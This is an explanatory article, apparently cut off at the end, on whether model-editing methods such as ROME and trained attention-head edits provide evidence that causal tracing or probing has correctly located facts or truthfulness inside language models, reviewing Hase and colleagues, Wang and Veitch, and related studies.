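# "Does Localization Inform Editing?" and the use of model edits to test interpretability claims

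## How facts were located in language models, and why edits seemed to confirm the location

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, often want to know which part of a network is responsible for a behaviour. They use "localization" to mean either a claim about which part is responsible or a method for arriving at such a claim. Model editing means changing a trained model's weights (the numbers that training sets) to alter a chosen fact or behaviour while keeping the rest the same. By 2022, many researchers used editing to check localization. They changed the part of the network they had picked out, saw the behaviour change too, and concluded that they had picked the right part.

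The best-known argument of this kind concerned facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a good language model continues with "Seattle", so something in its weights must connect the tower with the city. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues argued that such connections sit in one kind of component in the model's middle layers, and showed that they could rewrite the connections there. At the time, the evidence seemed to support their claim, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) later found that the localization method behind it does not predict where an edit will work.

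### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind GPT and most other language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in which Meng and colleagues did most of their work, has 48 of them, numbered from 0. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, the MLP layer, which works on one token at a time. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

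$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds, and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. The running sum is called the residual stream. McCormick (2025) compares it to an assembly line, where each component adds something to what it receives. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

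An MLP layer consists mainly of two matrices. The first expands the vector into a much longer list of activations. A nonlinear function transforms these, and the second matrix, $W_{proj}$, maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. The edits described below change $W_{proj}$.

Every layer adds to the same stream, so researchers can't tell from the answer "Seattle" alone which layer supplied it. To find out, they have to intervene in the computation.

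### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing to locate facts in a model. The method damages the input and then tests which internal state can undo the damage. It runs the model three times on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every internal vector. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" after the Space Needle prompt is 0.923.
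2. In the noised run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. In the restored run the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researchers overwrite the damaged vector with the clean one they saved. Everything after that point runs as usual.

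If the probability of "Seattle" climbs back in the third run, the restored vector carried information about the answer. Repeating the run for every token and every layer yields a grid of such recoveries. Meng and colleagues reported the plain rise in probability. Hase and colleagues divided it by the amount lost, which makes facts comparable with one another:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

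A value of 0 means that restoring the state had no effect, and 1 means that it recovered all of the lost probability. For example, if restoring the state at some layer raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5, the tracing effect at that layer is (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54.

The same procedure works on MLP outputs alone or attention outputs alone. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring MLP layers together and plotted the result at the middle of that group. They took this to mean that the decisive information builds up over several layers. Such a trace therefore identifies a range of layers, even when a researcher reads a single layer number off its peak.

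### What the traces showed

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the noised ones, a loss of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring was effective at two sites: the end of the prompt in the last layers, and the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first was expected, since the model produces its answer from those vectors. At the second, restoring the residual stream at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points on average, a little under half the loss. That token comes before "is in the city of", so the restored vector was computed without those words.

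At this earlier site, the MLP layers appeared to account for most of the effect. Restoring a run of MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention at the same token. In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in their noised state and then restored the residual stream as before. Restoring clean vectors in the lowest layers now had no effect, though restoring them in higher layers still did. So the low-layer vectors had mattered only because later MLP layers processed them. Freezing attention did not produce this difference between layers. Similar patterns appeared in GPT-2 models of other sizes, in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), and under several kinds of noise.

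Meng and colleagues hypothesized from this that middle MLP layers store facts. On this hypothesis, as the model processes the last token of a subject's name, these layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and output vectors that encode its properties. Attention in the higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

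The averages hid a good deal of variation between facts. For "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each fact, restoring a single vector at the subject's last token raised the answer's probability by an average of 11 points, to 19.5%, compared with 8.7 points when they used the same layer for every fact. Some of the difference comes from picking a maximum, but it would also appear if the peak layer varied from fact to fact.

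### ROME: rewriting a fact in one matrix

Causal tracing changes the vectors passing through a model during a single run. Facts persist between runs because of the weights, so Meng and colleagues wanted a test on the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), rewrites one fact by changing one MLP matrix.

The idea is to treat $W_{proj}$ as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key $k$ is the pattern of activations that a subject's name produces inside the MLP layer. The value $v$ is the vector that the layer then adds to the residual stream. With all the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and all the values as the columns of $V$, a working memory is a matrix $W$ for which $WK \approx V$. To insert a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$, say the Space Needle and a vector that leads to "Paris", one looks for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that keeps $\hat{W}K$ as close to $V$ as possible while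 satisfying $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and its solution is a formula:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The key $k_*$ comes from running the model on short random texts that end in the subject's name and averaging the activations at the name's last token. The value $v_*$ comes from using gradient descent to find an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The model's weights don't change during this search.

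In the formula, $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the desired value and the one the old matrix gives. The matrix $C = KK^T$ measures how keys overlap in ordinary text, estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia, and multiplying by its inverse shifts the change away from directions that many other keys share. The denominator scales the update so that the new matrix maps $k_*$ to exactly $v_*$. The update is "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. For any other key $k$, it therefore adds the same vector $\Lambda$ to the output, multiplied by the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$, which should be small if $k$ comes from an unrelated subject.

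To see whether an edit had changed a fact or only a turn of phrase, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. Each comes with paraphrases, on which the new answer should also win, and with prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should stay put. If the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome, the Louvre should remain in Paris. For 7,500 of these edits in GPT-2 XL, the percentages were:

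| Method | New answer wins on the edited prompt | New answer wins on paraphrases | Neighbours keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning, or ordinary further training on the new statement, either changed neighbouring facts as well or failed when the statement was reworded. ROME largely avoided both problems.

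The claim about location rested more on another comparison, in which Meng and colleagues ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token and compared the results with the traces. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, where both the paraphrase and neighbour scores peaked in the middle layers. Generalization to paraphrases was highest at layer 18, close to the peak of the average MLP trace, which was at a run of layers centred on layer 17. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, lowered the neighbour scores, or both. When Meng and colleagues instead edited attention weights at layer 33, where attention had its own peak in the traces, the model repeated "Rome" on the edited prompt but still described the Eiffel Tower as a symbol of France when the wording changed. They concluded that they had an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored,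 but also how".

In the appendix, Meng and colleagues report a result that fits less neatly. To give fine-tuning a fair chance, they searched for the layer where it worked best in GPT-2 XL. Based on tests with 50 facts, they chose layer 1 for plain fine-tuning and layer 0 for the limited version, both far from the traced site. They treated this as tuning a rival method, but it suggests that the best layer to edit depends partly on the editing method.

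### From a working edit to a location

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Causal tracing picks out a site, the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject.
2. Changing the weights at that site rewrites the fact. The change carries over to paraphrases, spares neighbouring facts, and works better there than elsewhere.
3. If tracing picks out a site and edits at that site rewrite the fact, the best explanation is that the site stores the fact.
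4. So the middle MLP layers store the fact.

The first two steps report experiments. The third infers that changing a fact means having found it, and researchers seldom argued for this separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, an earlier version of the same paper, came close to stating it when they wrote that being able to manipulate knowledge directly would "verify understanding of model structure". There was good reason to find the inference convincing. Tracing alters temporary activations and ROME alters permanent weights, so the two could easily have disagreed. Experiments also confirmed a risky prediction of the hypothesis, that a small change to a single matrix, computed on the assumption that the matrix is a memory, would behave like a change of fact.

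Other groups had reasoned the same way. Hase and colleagues cite ten studies that supported a localization by altering the neurons or weights it identified, and four more that did so with directions in a model's internal space. In one of the ten, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues studied BERT, an earlier model that fills in blanks. They scored each neuron in the MLP layers by raising its activation step by step from zero to its normal value and adding up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded. They then kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, which left an average of about four per fact out of nearly 37,000.

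Dai and colleagues tested the neurons they had identified by changing their activation. Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. For neurons chosen only for being highly active, both changes were below 2%. Dai and colleagues then edited the weights attached to the identified neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding a multiple of the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons the same way. They presented these edits as a proof of concept. When Meng and colleagues tried the method on a different model, GPT-2 XL, it had little effect. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% in the unedited model.

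Researchers concerned with AI safety took up the ROME paper quickly. A post on the forum LessWrong, *But is it really in Rome?*, called it "one of the most influential papers in the prosaic alignment community", meaning people who try to make current kinds of AI systems behave as intended. The post also reported some limits. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with the Colosseum. After an edit that made French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos, the model said that the founder of Amazon spoke Spanish. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME's edits work in only one direction. The method therefore rewrites a link from a particular name to a property, which is narrower than a fact in the everyday sense. The LessWrong author doubted that knowledge was as local as many readers had hoped, but still expected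 edits of this kind to lend some extra confidence to causal tracing.

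## What Hase and colleagues tested and found

Meng and colleagues had shown only that tracing and editing results match on average. Hase and colleagues asked whether they also match for individual facts. If tracing locates one fact around layer 6 and another around layer 20, editing should work best at layer 6 for the first and layer 20 for the second. A successful edit at a traced site can't settle this, because it doesn't show that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the change requires that site, or that no other site would have worked as well.

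### The design

The main experiment used GPT-J, whose 28 layers are numbered here from 1. Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of the CounterFact dataset. So that there was something to locate, they kept only the facts for which the right answer appeared in the first 36 tokens of GPT-J's continuation. About a third passed, which left 652.

For each fact, Hase and colleagues ran causal tracing on the MLP outputs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They kept the largest effect across tokens at each layer, which gave each fact one value per layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, in separate trials at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 was ROME's default for GPT-J, chosen from averaged traces.

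Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, which compares the probability $p$ of the new answer before and after the edit:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

One of the prompts is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the edit should replace "Spain" with "Sweden". Suppose the edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.95. That is an increase of 0.93 out of a possible 0.98, so the rewrite score is about 0.95. An edit that leaves the probability unchanged scores 0, and one that raises it to 1 scores 1.

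The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt, which keep the subject's name but put unrelated text in front of it. The neighborhood score checks for damage to similar subjects, such as Ripollès, a district in Catalonia that should stay in Spain:

$$\text{neighborhood score} = 1 - \frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{0.5 + |p_{\text{before}} - 0.5|}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to Ripollès being in Sweden, and the denominator is the most this probability could change in either direction. A score of 1 means the edit did not affect the neighbour.

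### The fact-by-fact result

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and used linear regression to test how well the edit layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score. They reported R-squared, the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for. The edit layer alone gave 0.947. That regression uses no information about the individual fact and predicts the average score for each layer. The tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Using both, and letting the influence of tracing differ from layer to layer, gave 0.948, so a fact's own trace added 0.001 once the edit layer was known.

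Hase described how the project arrived at this comparison in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. The group hadn't set out to check the tracing result, and the published findings replicated without trouble. But for about 20% of facts, tracing pointed to later layers. The group expected that they could easily improve editing by editing later layers for those facts and early layers for the rest, but editing early layers worked better even for the facts that traced to later ones.

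This is also how tracing and editing results could agree on average but not for individual facts. If 80 of 100 facts traced to layer 6 and the other 20 to layer 20, but edits at layer 6 always worked best, the average trace and average edit success would both peak at layer 6. Yet for the 20 facts that traced to layer 20, using the trace to decide where to edit would lead to the wrong layer.

The best layer to edit depends on the measure, however. Hase and colleagues also checked how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, by testing how well the edited model predicted text that the original model had written about that subject. Edits to later layers usually did better on this measure than edits to early ones.

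A single fact may not have a stable traced layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced a few facts in GPT-2 XL under different wordings. The tracing effect for the Eiffel Tower's location peaked at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the sentence, and the effect for the Space Needle's location peaked at layer 18 or 14. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that noise in the traces could explain some of the missing correlation. The peaks also depend on the window, which is the number of layers a researcher restores at once. In GPT-J, Hase and colleagues found that narrower windows moved the peaks toward the first and last layers, mostly because of how windows are cut off at the ends of the model.

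### Other editing problems and methods

Replacing Spain with Sweden is a different operation from tracing, which restores the right answer to a damaged input. Perhaps tracing predicts success only for edits that resemble it more closely. To find out, Hase and colleagues compared five editing problems:

- Error Injection, the original problem, raises the probability of a false answer (Sweden).
- Tracing Reversal raises the probability of whatever the model answers when noise hides the subject.
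- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the right answer (Spain).
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of the right answer, which is often well below 1 even when the model gets the fact right.
- Fact Forcing raises the probability of the right answer while noise covers the subject, as in causal tracing.

They tried each problem with four methods: ROME; MEMIT, a successor that spreads its update over several layers; and two versions of fine-tuning that limit how far each weight can move, one applied to a single layer and the other to five adjacent layers. The five-layer edits could cover exactly the layers that a trace had restored. The table shows how much R-squared increases when the tracing effect is added to a regression that already includes the edit layer.

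| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Tracing hardly helped with Fact Erasure. This may be the most surprising result, because one would expect deleting an old fact to require finding it first, even if a new fact can go anywhere. Matching the five edited layers to the five restored ones also made little difference.

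Fact Forcing with fine-tuning showed the largest gain, with R-squared rising from 0.697 to 0.724 when one layer was edited and from 0.634 to 0.666 when five were. Hase and colleagues attributed this gain to the noise in the input, because neither changing the target answer nor lowering a probability instead of raising it had made much difference in the other problems. Their explanation is plausible, since an edit that works on a noised subject has to supply what the noise removed, much as a restored vector does in tracing. But the gain is small, and Fact Forcing has little practical use. Even for Fact Forcing, an editor would do better to ignore the trace and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

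The main result also survived a series of checks:

- It held on ZSRE, a dataset of questions, and in GPT-2 XL. There the largest gain was about 0.02, again for Fact Forcing.
- It held when they restored ten layers at a time, as Meng and colleagues had, and when they measured tracing only at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its edit.
- With the original, unscaled measures from the ROME paper, the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006.
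- It held for another localization method, which sets MLP outputs to zero in a normal run and measures how much of the right answer's probability disappears.

Hase and colleagues also tested for the possibility that facts are spread so widely that any edit hits a layer holding part of the fact. They picked out the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak effect. If location matters for editing, it should matter most for these facts. But the edit layer alone gave an R-squared of 0.927, and adding the trace raised it only to 0.929.

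### Was there anything left to predict?

The headline figures are open to an objection that Hase and colleagues do not raise. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. If almost every edit succeeds, there are almost no failures for tracing to predict, and the correlation would be near zero whether or not location matters.

The regression on tracing alone had a reported typical error of 0.315 and explained almost none of the variation in the scores, so the scores must have had a standard deviation of about 0.32. Since the average was above 0.96 at every layer except 28, the scores could vary that much only if edits at layer 28 scored close to zero. The figure of 0.947 therefore mostly reflects ROME's failure in the final layer, and it is little help in determining which of the other layers is best.

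The edit layer left 5.3% of the variation unexplained, and tracing accounted for only 0.1 percentage points of that, or about a fiftieth. Some of these differences may be too small to mean much, so it helps to look at results with more room to vary.

For ROME, the edit layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in paraphrase scores, so scores still differed widely among facts edited at the same layer. Adding the trace raised this to 30.3%, a larger gain than for the rewrite score but still a small one. R-squared doesn't show whether stronger traces went with better or worse scores. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, facts with stronger traces had slightly worse results at most layers.

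Some of the other editing problems also left more variation for tracing to explain. In Fact Forcing, the edit layer accounted for 42% of the variation with ROME and 35% with MEMIT, and tracing added less than one percentage point to either. These shares don't measure how widely the scores differed in absolute terms, so they only partly answer the objection.

In a later and more direct experiment, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer with a variant of ROME and compared three ways of choosing the layer. On WikiBio, a dataset where edits often fall short, the best single layer for GPT-2 XL reached a rewrite accuracy of 0.826. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact raised this to 0.890, although some of that gain comes from choosing layers after seeing the results. A good localization method had plenty of room to help, but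 causal tracing's choice scored 0.689, worse than using the same layer every time.

The ceiling objection therefore weakens the main R-squared result, but it doesn't show that tracing is a useful guide to editing. It also weakens the older argument, because if ROME can rewrite a fact at almost any layer, its success at the traced layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

### How far the result reaches

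Hase and colleagues warned that results might differ for other methods, larger models or other kinds of knowledge. They tested two models of at most 6 billion parameters on short English prompts about simple facts, using localization and editing methods that worked on whole MLP layers.

Researchers who build editing methods have since tried newer models, and several now test layers to choose which to edit. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) cites the finding as its reason for testing every layer of Llama-3, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. Layer 1 performed best on many of the measures. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) gives the same reason for searching for the layers to edit in GPT-J. It chose layers 2 to 4, below ROME's default of 6.

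Datta and colleagues also found that, on most of their datasets, editing a single well-chosen layer worked nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. On CounterFact, the single layer scored 0.987 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.000 for the best layer per fact, and both scored 1.000 in Gemma3-12B. The best single layer differed from model to model. Where to edit seems to depend more on the model than on the fact, which is roughly what the 2023 regressions suggested.

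### Two different questions

In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing shows where a model's internal vectors carry information about a fact during a run, which may not be where editing the weights best changes what the model says. They did not conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

On this reading, the tracing results can still be valid. Hase and colleagues credit the method with showing that the subject's last token is important, though they say in a footnote that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence than the averages. The consequences are more serious for researchers who use edits to confirm a location, because if tracing and editing answer different questions, a successful edit is not further evidence for a localization claim.

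An edit can work in a layer where the trace doesn't locate the fact, and Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because the edit overrides the information from other layers. A strong enough addition to the residual stream at one layer might outweigh what five or ten earlier or later layers contribute. Their hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers. If the hypothesis is right, a trace would show which layers a model happens to use, while an edit would show only which layers could store the fact.

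In the AXRP interview, Hase gave the example of a fact that traces to layer 10 but can often be edited successfully at layer 5 or layer 15. Hase called the explanation speculative. A reviewer had asked for an experiment to test it, but the group saw no good way to run one because no good language model consists of a residual stream alone.

The paper itself raises a difficulty for the hypothesis. Later layers depend on what earlier ones give them, so it should matter where information enters the stream. As evidence, Hase and colleagues point out that freely swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it. They cite Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), but that paper, *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, stressed the model's robustness to such swaps. Swapping two adjacent layers of BERT lowered its accuracy on a language-understanding task by only about 2% on average, from an initial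 80%. Swapping layers that were farther apart generally did more harm. Hase acknowledged in the interview that people interpret these numbers differently, and said he considered a loss of two or three points substantial.

Later experiments on models closer to GPT-J make the difficulty look smaller, at least for the middle of the network. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Pythia models tolerate the deletion of a middle layer, and tolerate a swap of two adjacent middle layers even better. Disturbing the first layer, however, is catastrophic. In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), performance declined only gradually when the experimenters shuffled or reversed the middle layers. If reordering middle layers does only modest harm, it is less surprising that an edit can insert a new fact at any of several depths. But these experiments measured general performance,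 and a model could keep most of that while losing particular facts.

In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, Hase went further than the paper. Filan suggested that the experiment might have refuted its own starting assumption, that a belief sits in one part of the network. Hase agreed that this picture was simple and possibly naive, and said "we've probably disproved that". Hase thought researchers instead needed a detailed account of circuits, in which one layer represents some information, another transforms it, and a third reads the result. Saying that the assumption is probably disproved is a stronger claim than saying that tracing and editing answer different questions, which allows that a trace may be right about where a fact is. The 2023 experiment can't decide between the two claims, because a model might store a fact in exactly the layers that tracing identifies, and an edit to other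 layers might still change its answer.

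## The case that a successful edit says little about location

If editing one layer can change a fact stored in another, researchers need a way to judge how much they can infer about location from a successful edit. That depends on which of four possible claims they want the edit to support, because each needs different evidence.

| Claim about a site | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An edit here can change the behaviour | One edit at the site that works |
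| Edits work better here than elsewhere | Equally well-made edits at comparable sites, with worse results |
| Edits work better the higher a site's localization score | Edits at many sites, or for many facts, with success rising as the score rises |
| Only an edit here can change the behaviour | The best possible edits everywhere else, all of which fail |

Meng and colleagues compared layers and found evidence that ROME works better in the middle layers on average. Hase and colleagues tested whether edit success rises with the tracing effect and found that it hardly does. Some uses of localization also require that a behaviour can't change without involving the identified components. For example, a developer who hopes to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few components has to know that this is true of them.

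### Editing random attention heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a case in which the evidence from editing looked very strong. They started from Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), an existing method for making a language model more truthful. ITI works on attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

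To locate truthfulness, Wang and Veitch trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each head's output to predict whether an answer was true. They kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. ITI then adds a vector to the output of each chosen head while the model generates text. The vector points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Judge models scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Wang and Veitch multiplied the two averages, so a model couldn't score well by avoiding the questions.

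With ITI's rule-based edits, the 16 probed heads clearly beat 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect. But Wang and Veitch noted that the gap could have another cause, because ITI uses the same activation statistics to choose the heads and to compute the edits. If a head's outputs on true and false answers look alike, its probe does badly and the difference between the average outputs is mostly noise. An edit to that head could fail because the rule produced a poor vector, even if a better one would have worked.

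### Finding the optimal edits

To remove this problem, Wang and Veitch looked for the optimal edit at each location, meaning the most effective change that training could find there. They paired a truthful answer $y^+$ with a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$ and trained the edit with an objective called IPO, which minimizes

$$\sum_i \left[\log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+|x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_\phi(y_i^-|x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^-|x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

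Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi_\phi$ is the edited model's. The logarithm measures how much more the edit has raised the probability of the truthful answer than that of the false one. Training raises it to the target $1/(2\tau)$ and no further, which should limit side effects. At τ = 0.1, one of the settings used, the target is 5, so the truthful answer's probability relative to the false one's should rise by a factor of about 148.

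The edit itself was a rank-one change to the matrix that carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream. Wang and Veitch wrote it so that each head had its own part:

$$r_{\text{edited}} = r_{\text{original}} + (a \cdot o)\sum_h W_h b_h$$

The vector $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and $W_h$ maps the output of head $h$ into the residual stream. The edit adds the vector $b_h$ at head $h$, scaled by the number $a \cdot o$. The edit was confined to the chosen heads by fixing $b_h$ at zero for every other head.

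They first trained an edit with no such restriction, to see how much improvement was possible. They describe this as fine-tuning the entire model, though it changed only the attention output matrices. It achieved a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI.

Optimal edits at the 16 probed heads did about as well as the unrestricted edit. Optimal edits at the random sets were often just as good, even though the same sets had done very badly with ITI's rule. The success at the probed heads is therefore weak evidence for localization.

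Sixteen heads might give an edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and trained an optimal edit for each. Five of the 24 matched the unrestricted edit, and none of those five had high probing accuracy. If that rate holds across the model, about 210 of its heads would each be sufficient alone, and a random set of 16 would have a 98% chance of including at least one. Comparing sets of 16 was therefore a weak test of whether an edit's location matters.

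### How far the result carries

Wang and Veitch conclude that, for any behaviour, successful local edits provide "little to no evidence" that the edited location encodes it. One counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't guarantee a correct localization, but not how often edits mislead. Theirs comes from a single model and concerns a broad trait, truthfulness. There may be more ways to make a model more truthful in general than to change one specific fact.

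The single-head edits also weren't fully confined to one head. Each edit's vector was, but its strength still depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so other heads could have supplied information about when to intervene. And the probed heads kept a slight advantage on one measure, multiple-choice accuracy, which is based on the probabilities the model assigns to given answers rather than on the text it writes.

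*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) is a useful comparison because it trains a constant vector for each selected head, with no input from other heads. The paper reports edits to 3% of the heads in three other models. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, in percent.

| Model | No edit | Random heads | Heads chosen by probing | Heads chosen by LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
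| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Editing random heads produced most of the improvement in every model. Editing the probed heads added a further 10.5 points in Llama 2-7B and about 2 points in the others. These results somewhat support the claim that edits work better at the probed heads, but not that they work only there. LoFiT's own selection did best, but LoFiT picks the heads whose outputs are rescaled most in a preliminary round of training. These heads are useful to train, but they may not be where the model represented truthfulness beforehand.

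### How much a successful edit should count

These results can be put in terms of probability. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a certain head is the true location of a behaviour, and that an edit at the true location would surely work. Suppose also that edits at other heads work 5 times out of 24, as in the single-head experiment. If an edit at the suspected head succeeds, Bayes' rule gives

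$$P(\text{true location} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 5/24} \approx 0.55$$

The edit raises the probability that the head is the true location from 0.2 to 0.55, which is modest evidence. If edits worked at every control site, the probability would stay at 0.2, because the edit would have succeeded either way. If they worked at only one control site in 100, it would rise to 0.96. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often edits succeed at control sites, which a researcher can't know without trying some.

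Twenty-four heads are also too few to measure that rate well. A 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 24 runs from about 7% to 42%, which would put the final probability anywhere between 0.78 and 0.37.

The edits at the control sites must also be as good as the one at the suspected site. With ITI's rule, random heads seemed to fail so often that success at the probed heads looked like strong evidence about location. Training better edits removed most of the difference between the random and probed heads.

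Two studies from 2026 used random controls for "language neurons", which researchers identify as responsible for a model's ability in a particular language. One of them, *Language Unalignability*, compared a mask built from these neurons with an equally sparse random mask when adapting nine models. The located neurons had no demonstrated advantage, though the paper notes that this doesn't prove the two masks equivalent.

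By contrast, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shifting the activations of the identified neurons in Llama-3.1-8B damaged the model's performance in the target language, while equally large shifts at random neurons in the same layers had about 1% of the effect. This is good evidence that the identified neurons matter more than typical ones for that language. But the shifts at random neurons were fixed in size rather than optimized, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained edit elsewhere could do the same damage.

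### How an edit can work in a layer that does not hold the fact

Wang and Veitch showed that edits can succeed at arbitrary sites, but didn't explain how. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already described one mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They studied activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal state from one run of a model into another. Researchers can also copy only the part of the state that lies along one direction. If copying that part from a prompt about the Colosseum into one about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", the direction seems to encode the landmark's location.

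Makelov and colleagues showed that this conclusion can be wrong, because the direction may combine two parts that do nothing in a normal run. One part, called disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other, called dormant, could affect the output but stays the same whatever the input is.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output, because $h_1$ is disconnected from it and $h_2$ is always 0. An input of 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying only the component along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the second run into the first changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input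 were 5, although $h_3$ still holds 1, because the edit has used the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs to activate $h_2$.

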